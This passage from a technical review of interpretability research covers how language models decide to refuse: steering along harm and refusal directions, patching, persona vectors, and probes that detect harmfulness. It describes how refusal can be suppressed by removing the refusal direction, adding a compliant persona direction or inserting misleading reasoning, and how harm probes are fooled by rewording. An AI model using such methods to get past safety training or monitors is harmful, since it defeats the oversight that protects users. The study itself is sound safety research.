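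A similar problem came up in *The Pain Axis* (2026), which steers models along a direction associated with pain and lets them choose between buttons, some of which cause harm. The steered model chose harmful buttons more often, but it named the harmful button whichever question it was asked, so the paper does not interpret its choices as a preference for harm. In the reply inversion task, the equivalent would be a harmfulness vector that made "Certainly" more likely whatever the question. The vector also causes refusals in the ordinary format, which is evidence against this, but only for the models where it causes many refusals.

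### Random vectors of the same length

A large intervention can disrupt the model in general, which is a particular concern in the reply inversion task. Both effects of the harmfulness direction turn correct answers into incorrect ones, and general disruption would too. A model disrupted enough to choose between the two words at random would call about half of the harmless requests harmful and about half of the harmful ones harmless.

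The usual check is a random vector of the same length, or norm. The researcher draws a vector $g$ with random entries and rescales it to the length of the direction under test:

$$r = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} .$$

Adding $r$ at the same layer and tokens disturbs the activations by the same amount, but in a direction with no chosen meaning. Any effect that $v$ has beyond the effect of $r$ should come from where $v$ points. One random vector may be unusual, so it is better to draw many and see where $v$ falls among them. If $k$ of $n$ random vectors do at least as well as $v$, an estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

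$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1} .$$

With five random vectors, this can't fall below 1/6 even if none of them has any effect.

Random vectors often change a model's behavior too. For example, one caused refusals in Sarvam-30B. In *The Pain Axis*, when the buttons also promised relief, the larger model chose the harmful option about twice as often with the pain vector as with the median random vector. Without this control, the whole effect would have seemed specific to the pain vector.

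Vectors of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts. According to Reblitz-Richardson, a single entry of the residual stream accounts for 59% of the variation in Qwen2.5 7B's activations and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B's. A random vector has almost none of its length in that entry, so it may mostly push the activations in directions in which they rarely vary. If random vectors are instead drawn to match the model's own pattern of variation, nearly all of them in these two models point along the dominant entry and are nearly copies of one another. Reblitz-Richardson found that comparisons with such vectors could no longer distinguish one direction from another, and recommends first rescaling every entry by its typical variation.

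Zhao and colleagues report no random-vector control for their steering results, but some of their other results partly compensate. The refusal direction had almost no effect when added to the request alone, which suggests that not every vector changes the answer. In the experiment on kinds of harm, the direction for political campaigning changed far fewer of Qwen2's judgements than the matching direction, which reversed them all, whereas random guessing would have changed only about half. Adding and subtracting the harmfulness direction push the model towards opposite words, so a disturbance that always favoured one word can't explain both effects. None of these comparisons matches the lengths of the vectors, but together they make general confusion an unlikely explanation for the results on Qwen2.

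### A replication in two newer models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, who also wrote the note on calibration, repeats the harmfulness half of the reply inversion test on two newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. At first sight, the test seems modestly successful in both models.

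The Llama result did not hold in a stricter test, which used steering vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly the wrong way, towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

Llama 3.1 may still have a harm signal that steering can reach. A vector can be too short to work, and Reblitz-Richardson had an example in an earlier test with the plain difference of means, which had found no effect because of the vector's size. But a vector that was merely too weak would leave the replies unchanged rather than push them towards "safe", so something about the direction or the way the model uses it must differ from the account given for Qwen. The closely related Llama 3 had given the expected result in the original experiments, though with a question chosen to suit it and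 no random control.

The 33% flip rate for Qwen2.5 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper describes the matched control only for Llama and random answers could produce a rate of 50%. The Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 results together are still the best evidence that a harmfulness direction can change a model's judgement of harm, but they come from one family of models. The replication also gives no result for the refusal direction, so it does not test whether the two directions have different effects.

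Another experiment in the same paper suggests that, in Llama 3.1, the refusal direction affects more than refusal. The experiment measured three models' accuracy on 48 forced-choice moral judgements before and after removing the refusal direction. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 75% to 60.4% (from 36 correct answers to 29), while random removals of the same size left it at 74.7% on average. Accuracy rose from 75% to 79% in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and fell from 87.5% to 81.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. Both results were within the range of matched random removals.

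Seven answers is a small number, but the control and the effect of dose make the finding more convincing. At half strength, accuracy had already fallen by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 17), while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, as it had at the start. Random removals at twice the full strength left accuracy at 74%. The result doesn't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, because judging whether an act is wrong is a different task from judging whether a request could cause harm, but it conflicts with any general claim that the refusal direction carries only surface signals. The paper's patching experiments also suggest that refusal in Llama 3.1 draws on a broad range of moral content.

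### Steering recognition on ambiguous prompts

In the reply inversion task, the model gives a verdict. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead looked at how steering changed the model's interpretation of 100 ambiguous prompts they had written. Half were requests for narrative, such as a scene by the water, and half were requests for instructions, such as how to silence someone. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered the question about silencing with advice on asking politely for quiet.

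Their recognition direction is not the difference of means that Zhao and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless inputs after removing the contribution of attention heads associated with refusal, so the direction should contain less of the refusal signal. They also set the strength of steering differently. If the probe has weights $w$ and offset $b$, adding $\alpha w$ to an activation raises its score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. The strength that brings the probe to a target probability $p$ of harm is then

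$$\alpha = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - (w \cdot x + b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} ,$$

where $x$ is the activation measured relative to a reference activation. The method recomputes this strength as the model writes, so steering weakens as the probe's reading approaches the target.

A reply counted as a harmful reading if the model refused or produced dark or harmful content, with or without a warning. There were 100 prompts, so each percentage is also a count.

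| Model | Harmful readings before steering | Harmful readings after steering | Refused | Harmful content with a warning | Harmful content without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

The last three columns divide up the harmful readings after steering. Refusals made up 9.5% of them in Llama, 93.2% in Mistral and 93.8% in Qwen. Before steering, no model refused any of the prompts it read as harmful. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognising harm triggers refusal almost automatically in Mistral and Qwen, while Llama can recognise harm without refusing.

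The first half of this conclusion is hard to establish with this measure, which counts a refusal as evidence that the model read the prompt as harmful. In Qwen, 90 of the 96 harmful readings are refusals, and a vector that triggered refusal directly, without changing how Qwen understood the prompt, could produce the same figures. Llama gives clearer evidence of a changed reading, because 38 of its replies took up a dark or harmful theme and added a warning. In one, a calm scene by the water included the smell of burning rubbish. But Wu and colleagues don't report comparison rates for random vectors, and a direction that made the writing gloomier would also raise the count.

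The kind of prompt may account for some of Llama's low refusal rate. A grim story about a dog doesn't ask for help with anything harmful, so a model has little reason to refuse it, even after coming to represent the scene as threatening. Wu and colleagues report that Llama's responses to narrative prompts turned dark, while instructional prompts led to refusal. But all three models received the same mix of prompts. Only 50 prompts asked for instructions, so Qwen's 90 refusals must include at least 40 narrative prompts, and Mistral's 69 at least 19. The split between narrative and instructional prompts doesn't explain why those models refused to write stories that Llama wrote.

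### Two results for Llama

The 4 refusals in 100 prompts are also surprisingly few next to the 94% that Zhao and colleagues found when they steered Llama 3 towards harm. The other model was Llama 3.1, which has the same size and much the same design. One experiment used everyday instructions, while the other used ambiguous prompts, half of them narrative. The 94% is also the highest result from a search over layers, and picking the best layer favours a high figure.

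How the two teams obtained their directions could matter more. If the harmfulness direction from Zhao and colleagues contains some refusal signal, steering with it will cause refusals that steering with the direction from Wu and colleagues will not, since theirs should contain less of that signal. The coupling that Chua and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 makes this more plausible. If this explanation is right, much of the 94% came from $R$, and harm recognition alone rarely makes a Llama model refuse.

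That explanation does not fit the Qwen results. In Qwen, the direction that should contain less refusal signal caused refusals on 90 of 100 prompts, whereas the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues was much less effective than their refusal direction. Llama refused more readily than Qwen in one set of experiments and less readily in the other. Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast they found to architectural differences between the model families, but a fixed property of each family should have produced the same order both times. Differences in steering strength could produce the reversal, since bringing two models' probes to the same reading may require a much longer steering vector in one model than in the other. Testing both directions on the same models and prompts, at several matched lengths and against random vectors, would distinguish these explanations.

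## What the refusal decision reads and how it is made

Steering experiments show that a stronger harm signal can make some models refuse. Because the experimenter supplies that signal, they don't show what information a model normally uses to decide whether to refuse. The decision could depend only on an estimate of harm, or on everything the model has learned about right and wrong, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson tests these possibilities, mainly in OLMo 3 7B.

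### Copying part of one request into another

The experiment uses interchange patching, which inserts activations the model produced while reading another request. It needs pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral standing. One might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help handling the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request's run into its partner's, then measured how far the activation at a template marker just before the reply moved along the refusal direction. A second measurement used a direction for moral judgement, which is the difference between the model's mean activations before approving and disapproving verdicts.

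To find out which part of the content matters, Reblitz-Richardson also copied only the part that lies in a "moral subspace". This is a set of directions that come from comparing moral texts with neutral ones, such as a story about a driver who helps a fallen cyclist and one about a driver who waits for a traffic light. The directions are in order of how much variation they account for in these comparisons, so the subspace of rank 3 contains the top three. If $h$ is the activation in one run, $h_{\text{partner}}$ is the activation in the other, and $P_k$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the rank-$k$ subspace, the partial copy is

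$$h' = h + P_k\,(h_{\text{partner}} - h) .$$

The result is the share of the full effect that the partial copy reproduces:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{movement after copying the part in the subspace}}{\text{movement after copying everything}} .$$

A value of 0 means the subspace carries none of the effect, and 1 means it carries all of it. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests, 23 from a first run and 19 from a later replication.

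| Rank of the moral subspace | Share of the judgement effect | Share of the refusal effect | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

As the moral subspace grows, it accounts for more of the effect on moral judgement, but its share of the effect on refusal stops rising after rank 3. A single harm direction accounts for 0.33 of the refusal effect, slightly more than all 16 moral directions together. This is possible because the harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace. Random directions account for almost nothing at any rank.

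The top moral direction has almost no effect on either measurement, even though it captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts. A probe could use it to tell the two apart, but OLMo makes little use of it for judgement or refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson summarises the pattern with one adjustable number, a ceiling on what refusal takes from the moral subspace:

$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min\bigl(0.25,\; R_{\text{judgement}}(k)\bigr) .$$

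On this account, refusal and judgement use the same content up to the ceiling, which is roughly the level of the harm direction, and only judgement uses the content above it. The formula fits closely, but it was fitted to only four points, so it describes the pattern better than it supports the explanation.

### How strong the OLMo result is

The figures support the claim that refusal in OLMo responds more to harm than to moral content in general, but not that it responds only to harm. In the first 23 pairs, copying everything moved the refusal measurement by 0.0833. The harm direction alone moved it by 0.0261, and the moral subspace with harm removed by 0.0133. If the two effects can be added, they account for 47% of the total. The rest could come from aspects of harm that a single direction misses, the subject of the request, or particular words.

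Some of these effects are also close to the smallest change in refusal that the experiment could reliably detect, which Reblitz-Richardson had calculated beforehand to be 0.0238. The harm effect is just above that threshold, and the effect of the remaining moral content is below it.

The key comparison is between the shares of the judgement and refusal effects that the moral subspace carries. They differ by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to show whether the shares differ, and bases the claim instead on the flat refusal curve, which appeared in both runs. In the 19 new pairs, the refusal shares were 0.05, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20, with an interval that touches zero. Both runs used the same pairs for the judgement curve, so the second run replicated only the refusal result.

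The gap between the refusal and judgement effects also depends on the layer measured. The main results come from layer 16 of OLMo's 32 layers. At layer 12, the moral subspace carried 0.43 of the refusal effect and 0.53 of the judgement effect, a much smaller gap than at layer 16.

It is also unclear how well the measurement reflects actual refusals, because it tracks movement along the refusal direction. In a graded set of requests, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most serious ones. The study is a preprint by a single author and tests only one model in this depth. Reblitz-Richardson publicly registered the rules for interpreting the results beforehand and has released the data for each pair. These steps make it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but they can't make up for the small number of pairs.

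### Many components write the decision

The same preprint gives some idea of how OLMo assembles a refusal. At the template marker before the reply, activations vary along surprisingly few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th main direction, the ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

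This measure works as a count of effective dimensions because it equals $n$ when the variance is spread evenly over $n$ directions. At this marker it was 14.7 in OLMo, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. At tokens within the request itself it was above 33 in the first three models. Content that affects refusal therefore has to pass from the request into a representation with fewer effective dimensions, mostly through attention.

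In OLMo, many components write into that channel. The largest contributor among the attention heads accounts for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific output, the top ten account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. The small MLP networks supply 38% of everything written to the refusal direction at that token. None of the top ten heads simply copies the harm signal. Contributions to refusal seem more spread out here than in the early experiments on Llama 2, where patching six heads was enough to start a refusal. But those experiments tested what could trigger a refusal, whereas the OLMo figures measure what normally contributes to one.

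At the marker, the cosine between the refusal and moral judgement directions was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. All three are below the 95th percentile of random cosines in a channel this narrow (0.41 to 0.51). The patching results suggest that refusal is least independent of moral judgement in Llama, even though Llama has the lowest cosine.

### The other three models

At layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, the moral subspace carried 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgement effect, while a single harm direction carried 0.59 of the refusal effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Llama uses moral content broadly. Harm might instead take up several directions, most of which a single one would miss, so Reblitz-Richardson also tested a four-dimensional harm subspace. It covered 0.21 of the moral directions that drove refusal, while a subspace of the same size built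 from positive and negative sentiment covered 0.24, so the harm subspace had no special connection with those directions. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges in the preprint that the choice of layer 12 was partly a matter of judgement, though both models' figures at that depth come from the same procedure.

Llama also appears to make its refusal decision earlier than OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson ran 36 pairs of borderline requests in which one was slightly more harmful than the other. Copying in the less harmful content lowered Llama's refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14, but hardly changed it at layer 16 (−0.014, interval −0.084 to 0.052). Copying in the more harmful content still raised the signal by 0.142 at layer 16. OLMo's refusal signal could still fall at that layer.

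The result for Qwen2.5 7B is unresolved. The moral subspace carried 0.54 of its refusal effect (interval 0.42 to 0.69) and the harm direction 0.38, so Qwen's refusal probably uses more than a single harm direction. The gap between judgement and refusal was 0.12 (interval −0.04 to 0.25). With only 19 pairs, Qwen could resemble Llama or fall between Llama and OLMo.

For GPT-OSS 20B, the evidence is a comparison of directions, with no patching result. At the instruction-final token, the model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.977 with the harm direction and 0.001 with the rest of the moral subspace. But the refusal and harm directions at that token were computed from overlapping sets of requests, so they were almost bound to be similar. The much lower cosine of 0.16 reported for this model compares harm with a refusal direction from a later token. The reasoning that the model writes before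 it replies gives a fairer comparison. There, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content. This is consistent with a refusal decision that depends mainly on harm, but it doesn't show that harm causes the decision.

In GPT-OSS, the decision to refuse can depend on explicit reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that presented harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven that it had previously accepted. Reasoning that presented harmful requests as harmless led it to comply with 6 of 10 at first and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The samples are too small to give more than rough rates, but they show that this model does not always decide whether to refuse before it begins to reason.

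Reblitz-Richardson notes that Llama uses moral content most broadly and commits earliest, while OLMo and GPT-OSS mainly use harm and commit late or reversibly. The models also differ in developer, size and training, any of which could explain the pattern equally well.

### Moral judgement with refusal suppressed

If refusal is separable from moral understanding, suppressing the refusal direction should have little effect on moral judgement. This was the case in OLMo, where the refusal rate on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. Probes for moral content were still 100% accurate, but this is weak evidence, because a probe can stay at 100% even if the representation loses a good deal of detail.

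Removing the refusal direction from Llama lowered its moral accuracy from 75% to 60.4%, a much larger drop than random removals caused. On another set of harmful requests, the same intervention reduced Llama's refusals only from 90% to 47.5%, but eliminated them in OLMo and Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation for the lost moral accuracy is that Llama's refusal uses a broad range of information, so a refusal direction estimated in Llama would include moral content.

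A further experiment on OLMo complicates the earlier result. Temporarily removing the refusal direction at a single layer raised the number of refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. Half of the decisions changed, 33 from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance. Moral accuracy barely changed, from 74.2% to 75.0%. The direction clearly affects the decision, but it can't simply run from compliance to refusal, because removing it would then have lowered the refusal rate.

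Removing the moral judgement direction in the same way raised refusals from 62 to 74. All 12 decisions that changed went from compliance to refusal, and removing any of five random directions changed none. So even in OLMo, refusal may not be independent of judgement. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the content of the judgement influences refusal or the two directions merely lie near each other in the same narrow channel.

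These tests measure moral judgement, and harm recognition is a narrower ability. A model could judge everyday scenarios well but have lost some of its ability to tell which requests are dangerous, or the reverse. The closest test would suppress refusal and then ask the model about the harm each request could cause, in a format where a tendency to say "no" does not affect the answer.

### One switch or many

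All of this work follows Arditi and colleagues in treating refusal as something a single direction can represent. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) examine how many directions it takes to control refusal. They look for the smallest number that can both cause and suppress refusal while keeping replies coherent, and beyond which adding more directions makes little difference.

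One direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests in both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The success with Llama suggests that the partial suppression in Reblitz-Richardson's tests may be partly due to the method or the requests, not just the model. They also extracted directions with three statistical methods and found several distinct ones that worked about equally well, so a direction can be sufficient without being unique.

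They then studied refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the model to decline every request, including harmless ones. They computed directions for these refusals from refusing and willing replies to the same harmless questions, but even five directions didn't give reliable control. Refusals based on recognized danger and refusals based on an instruction may therefore come from different internal processes, even when the replies are similar.

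Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole families of directions that control refusal. They searched for directions by optimisation, favouring those that changed refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones as they were. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which any mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The mixtures form what they call a concept cone:

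$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Bigl\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Bigr\} \setminus \{0\} .$$

With two directions, for instance, $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$ should work as well as either one alone. Negative weights are excluded because they might make the mixture push against refusal.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, so Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter property, representational independence, in which intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected throughout the network. They found several refusal directions that also meet this standard, and conclude that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

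This conclusion goes a little further than the method allows. An optimiser searching thousands of dimensions for anything that changes refusals may find directions that later layers convert into a refusal, even if the model seldom uses them on ordinary requests. The cones show that many directions can affect refusal. Finding out which of them normally do would require patching along each direction between matched requests, as in the OLMo experiment.

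The optimised directions may also help explain Llama's loss of moral accuracy. Wollschläger and colleagues measured how suppressing refusal affects scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 52.8 to 48.7 with the usual difference of means, but only to 51.0 with an optimised direction. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference of means and to 56.7 with an optimised direction. The difference of means evidently includes material that isn't needed to control refusal. If some of that material is moral content, Llama's moral accuracy could fall even though refusal doesn't depend on it. Repeating the test of moral judgement with an optimised direction would help to decide between this explanation and Reblitz-Richardson's.

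In GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that cleanly controlled refusal. A refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals, and one taken from the end of the model's reasoning reversed none. A direction averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of refusals but made the replies incoherent. If a model keeps evaluating a request as it generates its response, there may be no single position or direction at which to intervene.

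### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examines eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen chat model. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others cover requests that need an ability the model lacks, questions with missing information, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests the model refuses by mistake. The researchers computed a direction for each category from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 that did not.

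In Gemma, the cosine similarities between the refusal directions for different categories were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or ability. At high strength, steering along almost any of these directions had much the same effect, and the model refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. Accuracy on a test set split evenly between the two stayed around 50%, the score of a model that always refuses, so steering this way does not make the model better at telling which requests it should refuse.

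The categories differed more under suppression. Removing the main safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. In a pooled test, removing a direction derived from a single category eliminated between 0 and 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, whereas removing one derived from a mix of all eleven categories eliminated 81.1%. The mixed direction eliminated 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen, although a few single-category directions also worked well in Qwen. The safety direction eliminated only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that safety refusals nearly disappeared, unless the two tests used very different requests.

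Averaging may explain why the mixed direction works so much better. In the earlier model of a shared part $S$ and a category-specific part $T$, a cosine of 0.5, about what the researchers measured, means that half of each direction's squared length is shared. In an average over eleven categories, the specific parts mostly cancel out, and the shared portion of the squared length rises to

$$\frac{\lVert S \rVert^2}{\lVert S \rVert^2 + \lVert T \rVert^2/11} = \frac{11}{12} \approx 92\% .$$

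Random variation between samples of 32 requests would also lower the cosines and average out in the same way, so some of the specific part may not reflect a real difference between kinds of refusal.

Sparse autoencoder features suggest a similar structure. For each category, the researchers selected ten features that were active much more often on refused requests than on accepted ones. A few of these features recurred across the categories, while others, such as those behind legal disclaimers, were particular to one or a few categories. All of them come from the token just before the reply. The researchers point out that the model commits to a response at this stage, so the shared features reveal little about how it represented the different requests earlier. Different judgements about a request could lead to the same refusal step.

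### How a model words a refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found that steering Gemma 2 9B along directions for different categories changed the wording of its refusals more than their frequency. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is not human. They tested requests that the model already refused, so the wording could change a lot while the decision changed little.

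One experiment used ten questions about the model's hidden instructions, to which Gemma usually replied with remarks about being a language model. Adding the difference in mean activations between harmful and ordinary requests raised the frequency of safety vocabulary, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the frequency was between 1.13 and 2.16. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now tended to say that answering could harm people.

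This helps interpret Gemma's claim that yoga can be dangerous, which could have been a stock justification for a refusal it had already begun. In the new experiment the model was already refusing and had other reasons to give, yet adding the vector still made it talk about harm. The vector comes from comparing refused harmful requests with accepted ordinary ones, so in the simplified arithmetic it is $H + R$. Since the model was already refusing, $R$ should have had little effect, and most of the difference in wording probably came from $H$ or from vocabulary that the vector carries directly. Word counts don't show whether the model's estimate of harm changed or only its vocabulary. The word list also includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from the model refusing in a more standard form.

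The reverse intervention, adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect on wording (0.21 to 2.75 matches per 100 tokens). Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the harmful-content direction contains both a category of request and the language for refusing it, while the other direction contains mainly the category. They reproduced the main effect in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where safety vocabulary rose from 1.72 to 6.37. The evidence so far covers only one model family.

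They also removed sparse autoencoder features associated with each category. Removing the harmful-content features lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the features for questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. However, these rates are based on recognisable refusal phrases. When a language model judged the replies to questions about the tested model, most of the lost refusals were softer deflections, and the tested model disclosed hardly any more than before. Counting phrases can therefore overstate how much removing features changes the decision to refuse.

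*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal post about similar experiments on Gemma, separates two nearly perpendicular directions for different categories of harm. But the experimenters say they can't yet prove that geometrically distinct parts of refusal have distinct causes, and they suspect that training data entangles refusal with helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Persona and the last stage of refusal

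After a model has registered harm and begun to form a refusal, later processing can still determine whether the refusal appears in the reply. Zhong and Li (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, 2026) studied a direction associated with a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When they added it late in the network, Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. However, 56.2% of Llama's replies were then incoherent or otherwise broken, and 42.2% counted as compliance.

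Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction again. In Llama, this restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. They conclude that the model first computes a refusal, and the persona then controls whether it is expressed.

The 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later restored refusal to 85.9%, and four layers later to 49.8%. These results are better evidence that the direction mediates the effect, because other layers had processed the addition by then. Removing the direction two layers before the addition had no effect, but there was nothing to remove at that point, so this is weak evidence for their view that the effect is confined to a band of late layers.

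The claim that the effect occurs late also depends partly on the design, since a vector added at a late layer can only influence what comes after it. Zhong and Li's second argument is that strengthening the refusal direction brought refusals back only when done late, and then only in part (to at most 65.5% in Llama). This fits an effect that comes after the model has computed the refusal, but it also fits simple subtraction. The persona direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so a long enough persona vector would cancel some of the refusal signal, and adding refusal afterwards would restore it. Repeating the experiment with the refusal component removed from the persona vector would distinguish between these explanations.

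The persona result can be consistent with the finding that refusal is settled by layer 16 in Llama 3.1, even though Zhong and Li removed refusals by intervening at layer 20. The patching experiment showed only that less harmful content no longer lowered the refusal signal at layer 16. A model could have finished assessing a request's harm by then, while the form of its reply still depended on later processing.

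## Whether the harmfulness signal tracks meaning or wording

Most of the evidence for a separate harmfulness signal comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The two sets also differ in vocabulary, topic and sentence form, so a probe could separate them by any of these. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that harm probes mostly learn such surface patterns. They tested chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

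### Probes that fail on new data

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activation of a prompt's last token in the model's last layer. The probes were support vector machines, which place a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections as the training data.

For a harder test, they trained each probe on Alpaca's everyday instructions and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on collections it had not seen. The probes were 79 to 95% accurate on Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, but 0 to 43% accurate on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. In the worst case, the accuracy of a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma fell from 99.4% to zero.

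Each of these test sets contains only one class, so accuracy is the share of requests on the correct side of the boundary. A general drop in scores on new data can't fully explain why the probes missed harmful requests. Such a drop could make a probe miss every harmful request while still ranking them all above the harmless ones, but in six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, it flagged 10.2% of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones.

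Sentence form is a likely reason, since ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and AdvBench consists mostly of commands. A probe trained to separate harmful questions from harmless instructions could succeed by detecting questions, and would then miss harmful commands.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. These were 84 to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone can separate the collections, but the probes may not have relied on it, since a probe that detected harm would score just as well. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were already 94 to 98% accurate on familiar data. High accuracy on these collections is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything as abstract as harm.

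### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests were only 8 to 37% accurate on these rewrites, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites into other sentence forms, accuracy returned to between 82.7 and 100%.

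Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional phrasing and trigger words, but the evidence for phrasing is stronger. Swapping "bomb" for "bread" removes the alarming word as well as the harm, so a probe that relied on alarming words would have classified the rewritten prompts as harmless. The probes did not, which suggests that they relied on the sentence form that the rewrites kept.

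The probes flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, which contain words like "kill". This suggests that the probes respond to trigger words, but the questions also share a particular style. Without a comparison set of similar questions that contain no alarming words, it is unclear how many of the false alarms come from the words.

The paraphrasing test also lacks a comparison with harmful requests paraphrased in the same way, for which Wang and colleagues report no results. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, that would strengthen the case that they respond to sentence form, but also mean that the restored accuracy did not come from detecting harm.

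### What a failed probe shows about the model

These tests are good evidence that the probes learned shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that the models lack a representation of harm, because a probe can learn a shortcut even when the same activation contains a better feature.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is $a$ for a harmful request and $-a$ for a harmless one, so it represents harm perfectly. The second is $b$ for one sentence form and $-b$ for another. If every harmful training example has the first form and every harmless one has the second, the two groups lie at $(a, b)$ and $(-a, -b)$. The difference of their means points along $(a, b)$, as does the best direction for a support vector machine, and the score of a new activation $(x_1, x_2)$ is

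$$s = a x_1 + b x_2 ,$$

with the boundary at zero. The table shows what happens when sentence form separates the training groups twice as strongly as harm does, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$.

| Test request | Activation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the form of the harmful training examples | $(1, 2)$ | 5 | Harmful |
| Harmless rewrite that keeps this form | $(-1, 2)$ | 3 | Harmful |
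| Harmless rewrite paraphrased into the other form | $(-1, -2)$ | −5 | Harmless |
| Harmful request from a collection with the other form | $(1, -2)$ | −3 | Harmless |

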